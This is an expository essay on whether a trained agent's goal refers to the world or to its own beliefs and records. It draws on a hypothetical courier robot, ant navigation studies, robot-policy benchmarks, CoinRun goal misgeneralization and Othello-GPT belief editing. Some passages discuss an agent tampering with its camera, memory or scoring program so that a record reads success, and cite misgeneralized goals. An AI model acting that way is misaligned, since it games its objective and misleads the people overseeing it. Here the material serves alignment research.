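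The pointers problem is a reason to be cautious about *which* feature of the world a goal concerns, but it doesn't support treating the goal as about representations instead. A goal about pictures raises the same problem, because we would still have to specify which arrangements of pixels count as a picture of the crate in G, and whether a drawing counts.

### What the view predicts

If the courier's goal is about the crate, it should spend battery charge to check where the crate is. In the worked example, looking raises the chance that the crate ends up in G from 90% to 98.6%. If having it there is worth 100 units of charge, the courier should be willing to spend up to about 8.5 units on the look and any second push combined. If the door to G were jammed, so that the courier couldn't go in and push again, looking would be worth nothing. A courier that wanted its average confidence to be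 high would be willing to spend just as much, so checking is evidence mainly against goals better served by not checking, such as the all-or-nothing belief goal described earlier.

The courier should also refuse tampering options that do nothing for the crate, even when they take no effort. This applies to photographs, edits to its memory and changes to the scoring program. It might take down a photograph that someone else had hung. But it would have a reason to accept tampering that protected the crate. If thieves were watching the same camera feed, a courier that cared only about the crate might cover the camera with a picture of an empty room.

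Suppose the courier can either have the crate returned to G while its own record still reads "lost", or leave the crate in H and have the record read "in G". The view's most distinctive prediction is that a world-directed courier that understands the offer will choose the real return, even though it will never notice the success. Everitt and Hutter compare their two kinds of agent to the two answers people give about Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions but makes whoever enters it useless to the real world. The reward-seeking agent would enter, and the utility agent would not.

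The courier's choice has a complication that the machine lacks. After the real return, the courier will believe that the crate is missing and may spend days searching for it. Even a courier that cared only about the crate and its battery might therefore refuse if it foresaw the search. The offer avoids this complication if the courier knows that its work ends as soon as it has chosen.

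## The view that behaviour cannot settle the question

On the third view of these experiments, behaviour alone cannot reveal what a trained agent's goal refers to, because another description of the goal that predicts the same behaviour is nearly always available. For example, a courier might have the real crate returned when it could have had a false record instead. This seems to show that it wants the crate, but perhaps it wants a particular record and also strongly dislikes the moment of accepting a false one. That goal concerns only what happens on the courier's side, and it predicts the same choice.

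### Four kinds of goal and one list of actions

The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes the case in general terms. It separates the agent from its environment ("Cartesian" recalls Descartes's division between mind and matter) and describes four kinds of things an agent could value. An agent could value states of the world, such as there being as many paperclips as possible. It could value its observations, like a robot that wants a perfect virtual reality around it. It could also value its own internal states, such as inner peace, or its actions, like a robot that only wants to twitch.

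Suppose an observer lists what the agent would do for every combination of observation and internal state. The list contains everything that behaviour could reveal, but several kinds of utility function can usually make that same behaviour optimal. One crude utility function gives a point to whatever action the agent takes in each internal state and nothing to any other action. A courier with that utility function fetches crates exactly as before, but it values the act of fetching when it believes that the crate is missing. The essay gives only tentative conditions for this construction. It may be enough that the agent never returns to an earlier situation and always acts the same way in the same circumstances.

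The essay's main example is Alice, who values the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. Alice learns about the world only by observing it, so a utility function over observations can reproduce her refusal by putting a huge penalty on the observation of entering the simulation. This holds even though her refusal seems to prove that she wants more than experiences. Alice also refuses drugs that would alter her internal state directly, and a utility function over internal states can reproduce this by penalising the state of having decided to take them. She would give her life for someone she loves, which a function over internal states and actions can reproduce by placing immense value on saving that person while believing them to be in danger.

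Some behaviour does rule out a kind of goal. Alice acts differently at different times, so she can't be valuing actions alone. In a world that contains only a switch, an agent that flips it at every step can't be valuing the switch's position, because it would leave the switch in the position it preferred. This assumes that its preference doesn't change from step to step and that it isn't indifferent, since an indifferent agent could do anything. An agent that keeps cycling through the same internal states, when it could stay in any of them, isn't valuing those states alone. These cases are unusually simple, and far more descriptions of an agent's goal could fit its behaviour in a courier's building.

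The argument does not depend entirely on Alice's penalties, which look contrived. Even without them, an agent that does not know it can fool its sensors will act the same whether it values its observations or the world. For goals about belief, probability theory shows that this equivalence is exact.

### Why the two goals can rank every plan alike

Let U(s) be the value of world state s. For the courier, U is 1 if the crate is in G and 0 otherwise. A courier with a representation-directed goal could instead value its belief b at

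V(b) = Σₛ b(s) U(s)

which here is just its confidence that the crate is in G. Suppose it is considering a plan. The plan will lead to some series of observations h, which the courier can't yet know. Once it has seen h, a courier that updates correctly will give each world state the probability P(s | h, plan). Before it starts, the value it expects its later belief to have is therefore

Σₕ P(h | plan) · Σₛ P(s | h, plan) U(s) = Σₛ P(s | plan) U(s)

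The left side averages V over all the beliefs the courier might end up with. The right side is the expected value of the world state itself. They are equal by the law of iterated expectations, because the probability of h times the probability of s given h, summed over every possible h, is the probability of s.

The equality holds for every plan at every future step, including plans the courier has never tried. If each action carries the same penalty under both goals, the goals rank all plans alike. This result is stronger than the earlier finding that ordinary training rewards the two goals equally on average.

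The derivation uses only the courier's own probabilities. The courier must expect its later beliefs to be correct updates on what it sees, but it need not be right about the world. So the calculation stays the same if somebody moves the crate without the courier seeing. When the move is revealed, couriers with either goal plan again from the new belief, and the equality holds from there. An experimenter who only moves the crate and later reveals the move therefore cannot tell the two couriers apart at any stage.

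Nearly the same is true of a goal about the camera picture. If the camera is right 95% of the time and the crate is in G with probability p, the picture will show it there with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. Anything that raises p also raises this probability, as long as no plan touches the camera. The only difference is that a courier with this goal will give up about a tenth less to bring the crate back.

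### Where the equivalence fails

The derivation fails if the courier foresees a way for its own belief to become false. Suppose it has found the crate in H. Fetching the crate always works and carries a penalty of 0.1, while rewriting its own memory carries a penalty of 0.01. Fetching is worth 0.9 under both goals. Rewriting is worth −0.01 to a courier that values the crate's position, but 0.99 to one that values its later confidence, however that confidence comes about. A courier that doesn't know its memory can be rewritten can't consider this plan, so the equivalence still holds.

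The courier's ranking of its plans depends on how it expects to form beliefs, not on how it will actually form them. If an agent had the belief inertia that Wang and colleagues found but did not know it, it would still rank its plans the same way under both goals.

The equivalence also depends on V increasing linearly with confidence. For example, the all-or-nothing belief goal could instead be met by any confidence of at least 0.9 that the crate is in G. The courier's confidence is 0.95. A check is always accurate and lowers the payoff by 0.01. A repair always works and lowers the payoff by 0.1, but the courier can begin one only after finding the crate missing.

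| What the courier values | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| The crate being in G | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Its confidence that the crate is in G | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Having a confidence of at least 0.9 | 1 | 0.985 |

0.985 is 1 minus 0.01 for the check, minus a 5% chance of losing 0.1 to a repair. A courier that values either the crate's position or its own confidence will check as long as the deduction for checking is at most 0.045. The courier with the threshold has already met it, so it would decline to check even if there were no deduction.

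Refusing one check is weak evidence, because a courier that wanted the crate would also refuse if it found checking more tiresome than the experimenter supposed. Varying the courier's confidence is more revealing. At a belief of 0.88, the threshold courier is wholly unsatisfied and would give up as much as 0.988 for the check, while the courier that wants the crate would give up at most 0.108. So the threshold courier won't give up even a little for a check when its confidence is just above 0.9, but will give up a great deal when it is just below. For a courier that wants the crate, the amount it would give up changes smoothly with its confidence.

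The experimenter could detect other curves for V when repair is impossible. With the door to G jammed, as in the earlier example, a look is worth nothing to a courier that values the crate or its own confidence. If V is the square of confidence, the look raises the expected value from about 0.90 to 0.95, so the courier will pay for it. If V is the square root, the look lowers the expected value from about 0.975 to 0.95, so the courier will pay to avoid it. A habit of looking left over from training could produce the same payments as the square, so the experimenter would also have to show that the courier knew the door was jammed.

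The equivalence also fails if the courier gets credit for the highest confidence in its success that it has reached so far. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and looks through the 95% accurate camera, again with no way of moving the crate. Half the time its confidence rises to 0.95. The other half its confidence falls to 0.05, but it keeps the credit for 0.5. Its expected credit is now 0.725, although its expected confidence is still 0.5, so it gains by looking until it gets a favourable picture. If its confidence has ever reached 0.95, it also has little reason to act after disclosure, because fetching the crate could earn it only another 0.05 and would lose it 0.1.

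### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

The courier examples compare goals that somebody has already written down, but an observer usually starts with only a record of past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer can use such a record to predict what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent has an internal causal model and chooses whatever the model predicts will give the most utility, and that the model correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the training environment.

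Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Its developers want to use it on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two causal models that both match every probability in the training records. In one model, treatment 1 would succeed in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would succeed in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. The AI will choose treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second.

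An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative does better under every model that fits the records. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer assumes the worst about the alternative and the best about the decision in doubt. In the training records, 40% of patients had the relevant blood pressure. For treatment 1, the alternative, the observer counts only the successes seen at that blood pressure, which are 40% of all patients. For treatment 0, the observer counts its 20% plus all of the 60% whose blood pressure was different, for a total of 80%. Since 40% is less than 80%, the observer can't rule out treatment 0.

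If the new condition was equally common under both decisions, the observer can therefore rule out a decision only if the condition was present more than half the time in training. Training runs could not determine what the courier would do when an experimenter forces its picture and the crate's position to disagree if the two disagreed in only 5% of those runs. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows that something will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision.

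These results also depend on the observer knowing the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues relax this by supposing that the medical AI has adopted a proxy, its own notion of how the disease is progressing, in place of the biomarker that its developers measured. Without some assumption about how the proxy relates to the biomarker, the observer cannot infer from behaviour in training which treatment the AI will prefer for the new patients. Even if the observer can assume that the proxy indicates health at least 90% of the time when the biomarker does, the AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, could be as low as −0.64. The lowest possible value with a known utility was −0.4. A camera picture that nearly always matches the crate is also a proxy of this sort, so its good record in training does not determine what the courier will choose later.

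The theorems limit what an observer can predict from an agent's old behaviour, but an experimenter can still put the agent into the new environment and watch it. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments gives tighter bounds. Some questions still can't be answered, even when the agent's utility is known and the environment is familiar. For example, an observer can't tell from the records whether the AI believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different social group.

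A related difficulty is that observing an agent's policy is not enough to identify its model of the environment. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour is close to the best possible. If the courier leaves the crate in H, one observer might conclude that it doesn't care about the crate. Another could conclude that it cares a great deal but mistakenly believes the door to G is usually jammed.

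Lu and colleagues also give a method for estimating the success rate that an agent's behaviour implies for an action. They give the agent pairs of alternative goals, such as making the action work exactly 30 times or exactly 31 times in 100 tries, and see from its first move which one it pursues. As the numbers rise, its preference switches near the implied rate. In one comparison at 100 tries, this pinned down the rate to within 0.67 percentage points, while the comparable guarantee in *General agents contain world models* was 5.31 points. The method works only where the agent performs well and the experimenter can check the true rate independently. The experimenter must also be able to give the agent its goals, but the courier's goal is what is in doubt.

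*General agents contain world models* describes a triangular relationship between an agent's environment model, goal and policy, in which an observer can work out any one from the other two. Inferring the goal fully, however, requires the agent's optimal behaviour in several environments. Someone who knows only the courier's policy therefore also needs its goal or its environment model to infer the other. A separate measurement of the courier's belief can supply the environment model.

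### Whether there is a fact to find

The arguments so far allow that the courier has one goal or the other, though its behaviour doesn't reveal which. Interpretationists doubt that it must have one rather than the other. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the position to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this account, having particular beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that makes sense as rational given them. If "it wants the crate in G" and "it wants to be confident that the crate is in G" make equally good sense of everything the courier would do, no further fact makes one of them true and the other false.

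*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the possibility that several sets of beliefs may give the same predictions about a language model in every situation that matters, and that there may be no "ground truth" about which set the model has. The problem is milder with animals, because an observer can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can work out its beliefs from that. With language models, the observer is unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

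Interpretationism leaves room for experiments to discover differences in agents' goals. On this view, an agent's goals depend on what it is disposed to do, including things it has never had the chance to do. If one courier would rewrite its memory and another would refuse, an interpretationist can say that they have different goals, and that an experiment would be discovering a real difference. The position implies that nothing remains to be discovered only when every possible test gives the same result. That may be right for a courier that has stopped learning and has no representation of its own memory or camera. Since it can't consider tampering, it may have no dispositions that would favour one description of its goals over the other.

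### Simplicity and mechanism

One reply to the whole argument is to choose the simplest description that fits the agent's behaviour. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws an analogy with computer science. For any nondeterministic automaton, a simple machine that can follow several paths through its input at once, there is a deterministic one that accepts the same inputs. The deterministic version usually needs exponentially more states, so it seems reasonable to call a machine nondeterministic when that description is much shorter. Likewise, "Alice values the world" is shorter than a list of observations that she values, with special penalties attached.

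The reply is most persuasive when the experimenter has made predictions in advance. Suppose the courier refuses to hang a photograph in front of the camera, and the sceptic adds to its supposed goal a penalty for seeing itself hang photographs. The courier then refuses to rewrite its memory, and the sceptic adds another penalty. The experimenter, who took the courier's goal to be about the crate, predicted both refusals before anyone offered the options, while the sceptic added each penalty only after seeing the result. The sceptic is right that some representation-directed goal fits any set of results, but experiments usually compare particular goals stated beforehand.

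Simplicity does not always determine which goal to attribute to a system. A thermostat responds only to the temperature around its sensor, and each reading puts it into exactly one internal state. Describing it as valuing the reading is as simple as describing it as valuing the state. The essay also concedes that there is no agreed measure of simplicity for goals. A goal that is short to state in English may be hard for a network to learn from pixels.

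The other reply is to look inside the agent. Two agents can behave identically and still compute their actions differently. If the courier plans by predicting outcomes and scoring them, researchers could test whether the score depends on the predicted position of the crate or on the predicted picture by changing one prediction and holding the other fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a similar approach to language models. They look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and use interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, to argue that the models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

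This reply matters even to an interpretationist, because knowing how the courier scores its plans would help predict what it would do with options nobody has offered it yet. But a trained network may have no separate scoring step to find. *General agents contain world models* adds two warnings about research into a network's internals. When researchers train a second program to read a network's internal activity, it can be unclear whether the information was in the network or in the program. And if they confirm a representation by altering it and seeing the agent adapt sensibly, they may be assuming the world model they set out to find. Researchers studying the courier could guard against this by locating the representation in runs where the camera worked, then testing whether it predicts the courier's choices when the picture is wrong.

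## Experiments that change the world and leave the belief in place

The simplest hidden change is to move the crate while the courier is looking elsewhere, so the courier's belief about its location becomes false without the courier receiving any new evidence.

### Ways of hiding a change

Moving an object out of sight works only on an agent that remembers what it has seen. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot with a very plain memory. For each object o, it stores the region where the robot last saw the object and the time t of that sighting:

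m_t(o) = (region of o, t) if the robot sees o at time t

m_t(o) = m_{t−1}(o) if it doesn't

If someone moves a cup while none of the robot's five cameras can see it, the entry for the cup stays the same. The planner still receives the old region, along with the time since the last sighting.

Many robot policies have no such memory. *ActiveArena* (2026) describes a task in which a robot must turn an object round to see the colour on its back, then sort it by that colour. π0.5, a robot-control model that acts without a record of earlier steps, inspected the object, failed to retain the colour, and kept inspecting it again. Such an agent stores no belief that could persist after a hidden change to the world.

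An experimenter can also let the agent keep looking but interfere with what it sees. Switching off the courier's camera feed cuts off new evidence, while replaying an old picture gives it new but false evidence that the crate is in G. If the courier expects people to move crates, its confidence that the crate is in G will fall while the feed is off but stay high while the old picture is replayed.

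When a language-model agent uses software tools, the experimenter can alter a file or database between two tool calls. The agent's context still holds the earlier contents, and the agent may keep using them until it reads the file or database again. The experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as the world state. Deleting a booking record changes the world if the task is to keep a seat reserved, because the record more or less is the reservation, whereas an inventory file is only evidence about the crate if the task is to keep a crate in G.

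Some agents anticipate changes that they can't see. *Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) compares two systems searching for a cup that had moved. The one that remembered only the last sighting went to a pantry rack and found it empty, while the other predicted that the cup would be in an office and went there. Since an agent like the second can change its belief without seeing anything new, "leaving the belief as it was" has to mean leaving it as it would have been if nobody had touched the object, which an undisturbed run of the same length can show.

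### Decoding the belief before and after

An experimenter can read an agent's memory directly if it is a list, but a belief inside a neural network is harder to check. Researchers usually train a second program, called a *probe*, to read the belief from the network's internal activity.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* illustrates how coarse the result can be. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of grids between 7 and 15 cells wide, and the model moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The model could see the whole map, so the experiment did not test a hidden change, but it is still a useful test of decoding because the researchers knew exactly what evidence the model had.

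For each cell, the probe received the model's activity and the cell's coordinates, and had to predict whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network probe got about 70% of cells right, and 75.7% at best, on grids 11 cells wide. A simpler linear probe got 39.1% right on the same grids. The better probe correctly labelled the true goal cell between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. When the researchers kept only the cell it rated most likely to be the goal, that cell was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even in the largest grids.

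An experimenter who moved the goal by one cell therefore could not use this probe to tell whether the model's belief had moved too. The probe was also less accurate on activity recorded after the model reasoned about its move (60%) than on activity recorded before (75%). An experimenter who took one reading before the reasoning and another after it could mistake this loss of accuracy for a change of belief.

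A probe check on a hidden change succeeds if the decoded belief stays the same, but a useless probe would also give the same reading twice. The runs in which the agent watches the object move can also expose such a probe, because they show whether it registers a real change of belief.

The agent must also use the decoded map to choose its actions. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal on the probe's decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. This is decent evidence that the probe had found something the model acts on, but even more of the moves, about 87%, were optimal on the true grid. The researchers think that reducing a blurred goal to a single cell discarded some of the model's uncertainty.

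They also tried to change the model's choices by copying in activity from a run where the agent or goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they replaced the activity in every layer, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing it in single layers, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect on its choices. A probe can apparently read a belief in one part of the model while the belief affects action through a different part.

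### Desert ants and the home vector

The clearest natural case is in ants, many of which find their way home by *path integration*. They track the direction and distance of each stretch of a journey and add these up into a *home vector*, a running estimate of the straight line back to the nest. An experimenter can make the vector false by picking up the ant and putting it down somewhere else, where following the vector no longer leads to the nest.

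Yilmaz, Gagnon and colleagues (2022), in *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, trained ants to visit a feeder 1.25 m from their nest, then carried 14 of them from the feeder to an unfamiliar spot 50 m away. The ants ran towards where the nest would have been if it had moved with them. After 41.5 cm on average, they turned and began to search. Yilmaz and colleagues caught another 14 ants just before they entered the nest, when their home vectors were almost zero, and released them at the same spot. These ants showed no consistent direction and searched around the release point. Both groups had the same surroundings and similar handling, so the stored vector is the likely cause of the difference. The comparison therefore serves as a manipulation check that doesn't require decoding the ants' brains.

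*A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* (Waldner and Merkle, 2018) describes how desert ants search for their nest by walking in loops that keep returning to the starting point and gradually widen. The ants therefore search most thoroughly where the nest is most likely to be. They search more widely after a longer foraging trip, when their path integration will have built up more error. The model reproduces recorded searches with a few equations that use only the distance from the starting point, the direction of the last step, the home vector and random noise, so searching in this way doesn't require an elaborate representation of a nest.

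In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) put the vector in conflict with the smell of the real nest. They worked with *Cataglyphis fortis*, which forages alone on the Tunisian salt pans and follows the carbon dioxide drifting out of its nest entrance for the last stretch home. They flattened the mound over the nest to remove visual cues and put out cookie crumbs 12 m from the nest, at right angles to the wind. When an ant took a crumb, they carried it to a distant line drawn on the ground, parallel to its usual route, and let it run.

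Some ants ran 2 m before Spehr and colleagues caught them again, with 10 m of their vector left. Others ran the full 12 m. A third group ran the 12 m, failed to find a nest, and searched until they were 10 m from where the search began, which gave them a new 10 m vector pointing back to that spot. The researchers then released each ant half a metre downwind of a nest and recorded whether it entered within a minute.

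| State of the home vector | Nest upwind | Ants that entered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m left from the foraging trip | Own | Under 10% |
| Fully run off | Own | 97% |
| 10 m built up while searching | Own | 70% |
| 10 m built up while searching | Another colony's | About a third |
| 10 m left, after 10 minutes' wait in the sun | Own | 20% |
| 10 m left, after 60 minutes' wait | Own | 20% |
| 10 m left, after 120 minutes' wait | Own | 24% |

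When the nest was half a metre away, ants with 10 m left from the foraging trip mostly ran away from it in a fairly straight line. Searching ants behaved differently, but building up a search vector took about ten minutes, so the waiting conditions tested whether time or heat explained the difference. Neither did, and even waits in the sun that killed a dozen or more ants made no significant difference to how many survivors entered the nest.

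The smell of a nest was ambiguous evidence that the ants were home, because every *C. fortis* nest gives off carbon dioxide, and the residents attack strangers. An ant whose vector puts home 10 m away is probably smelling a neighbour's nest, so running on is sensible given what it believes. Once it has reached the expected place and found nothing, it has reason to trust the vector less and the smell more. But a fixed rule to disregard plumes until the vector has run out once would produce the same pattern without the ants weighing any evidence. Spehr and colleagues leave open whether the ant has two separate vectors or a single one whose effect depends on whether the ant is homing or searching.

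The experiment is also a limited measure of how reliably ants follow the vector. Spehr and colleagues discarded the few ants that strayed more than a metre from the line, so they partly selected the sample for following the vector. They also tested only one vector length, 10 m, against the smell.

### Trained agents that remember where things were

Tests of *object permanence*, the ability to keep track of things out of view, use nearly the same design with trained agents. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, placed a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated room with three identical boxes. An object jumped out of each box in turn and went back in. The lids closed, the agent had to face away, and the experimenters then asked it to go to the box holding a particular object.

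An agent with a memory built for detailed recall learned the task even with 30-second delays after each object appeared. An agent with a more standard memory barely beat random guessing at those delays. Since the closed boxes look alike, the successful agent must have used stored information to choose between them.

Lampinen and colleagues left each object in its box. If they had swapped two of the objects while the agent faced away, the task would have included a hidden change, and an agent relying on its memory should go to the wrong box. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) similarly tests whether robot policies can retrieve objects from behind clutter, under other objects or inside drawers. An experimenter could adapt these tasks in the same way, as long as the policy had first seen where the object went.

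A physical robot can miss a change in the world for longer than the experimenter intends. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) reports trials on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot whose memories of objects could go out of date. Its vision system sometimes produced identical detection histories whether an object was still there or someone had removed it. Looking again from nearly the same place added little, because it tended to repeat the same error. The researchers stopped the robot from using an unsupported memory as a destination, without deleting the memory or concluding that the object was gone. This kept the robot from choosing the outdated destination again in all three situations they compared. Without this fix, a robot might keep returning to an empty spot because it had never received good evidence that the spot was empty.

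### When the agent could see the change

Robot arms often reach for an object's old position even when the new position is in plain view. This needs a different explanation from the similar response to a hidden change.

Most of the evidence comes from variations on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that success rates above 90% on the original tasks could fall to zero when they rearranged the objects. In one test, they removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters left the movement nearly unchanged.

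The size of the effect depends on the disturbance. The model OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 71.8% of the LIBERO-Object tasks under the layout changes in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). It succeeded in 0.6% of the same tasks when Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the target with another object.

Zhang and colleagues compared six models on five of these tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the models, it closed almost exclusively at the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. To see whether π0.5 had registered the move, the researchers examined its *attention*, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on information from another. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position in the image rose from 0% to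 30%. In an older model, π0, attention did not follow the bottle.

Attention alone doesn't prove that a model uses what it attends to, so Zhang and colleagues cut the connections. For this test they used a stricter count, which left out attempts in which the moved object sat at another task's usual target position. By that count, the intact π0.5 reached the object 29 times in 200.

- When they blocked the route by which the instruction affects movement through the image, it never reached the object.
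- When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to movement, it reached the object 64 times.
- With the objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm reached the object 199 times in 200.

π0.5 thus had information about the new position, and this information affected the arm. But the instruction also pulled the arm towards the place where the object had been in training, and that pull usually won. Training had never forced a choice between the two because both led to the same place. It would be misleading to call this an old belief that survived a hidden change. The agent had received evidence of the change, and nothing suggests that it remembered seeing the bottle in the old place during that attempt. π0 fails in the same outward way with much less sign of having located the object at all.

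Another experiment made a visible change to CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns its reward by touching a coin, which in the standard training levels is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The coin was on the screen, so the natural reading is that training had given the agent a goal, or a habit, of going right.

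Such an agent can still collect many coins. In a later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so most of those coins may have just been on the way.

Training can break the link between an object and its usual place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. *RageVLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot arms by placing every object at random during training and giving the policy the objects' positions as an input. The policy's performance fell far more slowly than π0.5's as the test objects moved further from their original places.

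### Inferring intention from interventions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns experiments like the CoinRun one into a formal test of intention. It starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would remove its reason to prefer its action. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow without her. She also wets the path, but she doesn't intend to, because she would still water the plants if the path were certain to get wet anyway.

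To apply this without looking inside the agent, Ward and colleagues describe it by a function Γ, which takes a causal model M of the environment and returns the policy that the agent adopts there. Let M* be the same environment, except that the outcome in question will occur whatever the agent does. Leaving aside conditions that exclude side effects and outcomes caused by chance, the agent intends the outcome if

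Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M*)

In CoinRun, placing the coin directly in front of the agent roughly guarantees that the agent will get it. The standard agent still runs to the end of the level, so by this test getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with varied coin positions no longer runs to the end, so it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and changes policy only for a strict gain. In practice, they also assume that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. They give an example in which an agent's model differs from the facts. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who, unknown to Louis, is his uncle.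 Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this killing, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle are two people.

The intervention may also give the agent more information than the observer intended. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. It refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn the recipe. More likely, the added sentence drew its attention to what the text was for.

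A hidden change deliberately violates the assumption of a shared model. Suppose an engineer secretly bolts the crate to the floor of room G, so it will stay there whatever the courier does. The courier keeps guarding the crate, and a careless observer would conclude that the courier never intended it to be there. If the engineer tells the courier about the bolts, the courier should stop guarding whether it wants the crate to be in G or wants to be confident that it is, since the bolts guarantee both.

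The courier's continued guarding establishes that its belief controls its action. All three views of its goal predict this, so the result can't decide between them. It is evidence against the idea that the current state of the world controls the courier directly. However, a simulated courier might be receiving the crate's true coordinates because a programmer forgot to remove them from its inputs, or a real one might hear the crate's wheels in the corridor. The experimenter can check for this by secretly moving the crate to room H in some runs and to another room in others, while keeping everything the courier is supposed to observe the same. If the courier's route varies with the crate's real position, it has a source of information that the experimenter missed, so the change wasn't hidden from it.

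## Experiments that change the belief and leave the world in place

If the courier keeps its records as a list, an experimenter can change the crate's entry from room G to room H. In a trained network, the belief is instead a pattern in the thousands of numbers, called activations, that the network computes between observation and action.

Editing this kind of belief takes more work. Researchers first train a probe to read a feature, such as the crate's room, from the activations. They then pause the network partway through its computation, alter the activations until the probe reads "H", and let the computation finish. Finally, they compare the resulting action with the actions that the true and edited states call for. If the courier drives to H, it was using the representation they edited, which a probe alone can't establish.

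### Othello-GPT and its hidden board

The first clear case involved Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares in the order of play, so the training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because a version trained on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

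A probe could read the whole board from the model's activations, with errors on under 2% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network. To edit the board, Li and colleagues picked one square and the disc they wanted the model to represent there. Let x be the activations at the latest move, B′ the edited board, and L the probe's error when it tries to read B′ from x. They repeatedly applied

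x ← x − α · ∂L(x, B′)/∂x

where α is a small step size. Each step moves the activations in the direction that most quickly makes the probe report B′.

Li and colleagues repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the eighth because editing one layer was not enough. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the true board, and in one example the next layer changed the disc back.

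The list of moves stayed the same, so the true board did too. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the researchers took the model's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves they included and the legal moves they missed. They did this for 1,000 boards that can be reached by legal play and 1,000 that can't. The unreachable boards are the stricter test because no game in training could have led to one.

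The probe in this experiment was itself a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes had been looking for the wrong thing. The model represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and not as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. The edit then became a single addition in each layer,

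x′ = x + α · d

where d is the direction that the probe associates with, say, "mine".

| Edit | Average errors if the model ignored the edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated small steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Repeated small steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One addition per layer, changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One addition per layer, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

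After the edit, the model's predictions matched the false board almost perfectly. The change of labels matters as much for the courier as the low error does, because an engineer who searches the courier's network for "the crate is in G" may find nothing if the courier represents the crate as "two doors to my left".

Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes its representation of the board. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal. Edits to the board representation still worked on 1,000 late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model apparently uses both the representation and the shortcut.

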